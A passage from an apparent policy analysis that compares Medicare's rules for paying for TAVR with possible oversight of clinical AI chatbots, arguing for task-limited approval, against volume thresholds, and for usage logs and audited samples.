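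Medicare can also tie its approval to a specific use. Under the 2019 rules, it paid for TAVR outside the FDA's approved uses only within a clinical study. A head office could likewise approve a chatbot for a list of tasks and require a trial for anything else. A unit might be good at checking meeting summaries and poor at checking drug doses, and one approval for the whole chatbot would cover both. But a task limit would be easier to break by accident than Medicare's limit on TAVR, because anyone with the chatbot can paste in a medical record.

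Volume also means something different for AI. A cardiologist who does more TAVRs gets more practice at the procedure, but a nurse who sees more AI alerts may have less time for each one. High volume makes a change in the error rate easier to detect, but only if somebody records which outputs were wrong. A minimum number of outputs would therefore be a poor gate for AI, because it would favor busy units without showing that they catch more errors.

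The lack of records is the most serious difference. A TAVR has a date, a named patient and an outcome that is hard to miss if the patient dies. An AI error may leave no such trace, and VA could not identify the notes its chatbots had written. An AI registry would have to begin with a log of when staff used the system, for what task, and whether they changed its output, which is simpler than tracking Medicare's eight outcomes. Auditors could then check a random sample from each unit and pool the results of small units with similar staffing, as the TAVR registry had to do with small hospitals before their higher death rate became visible.
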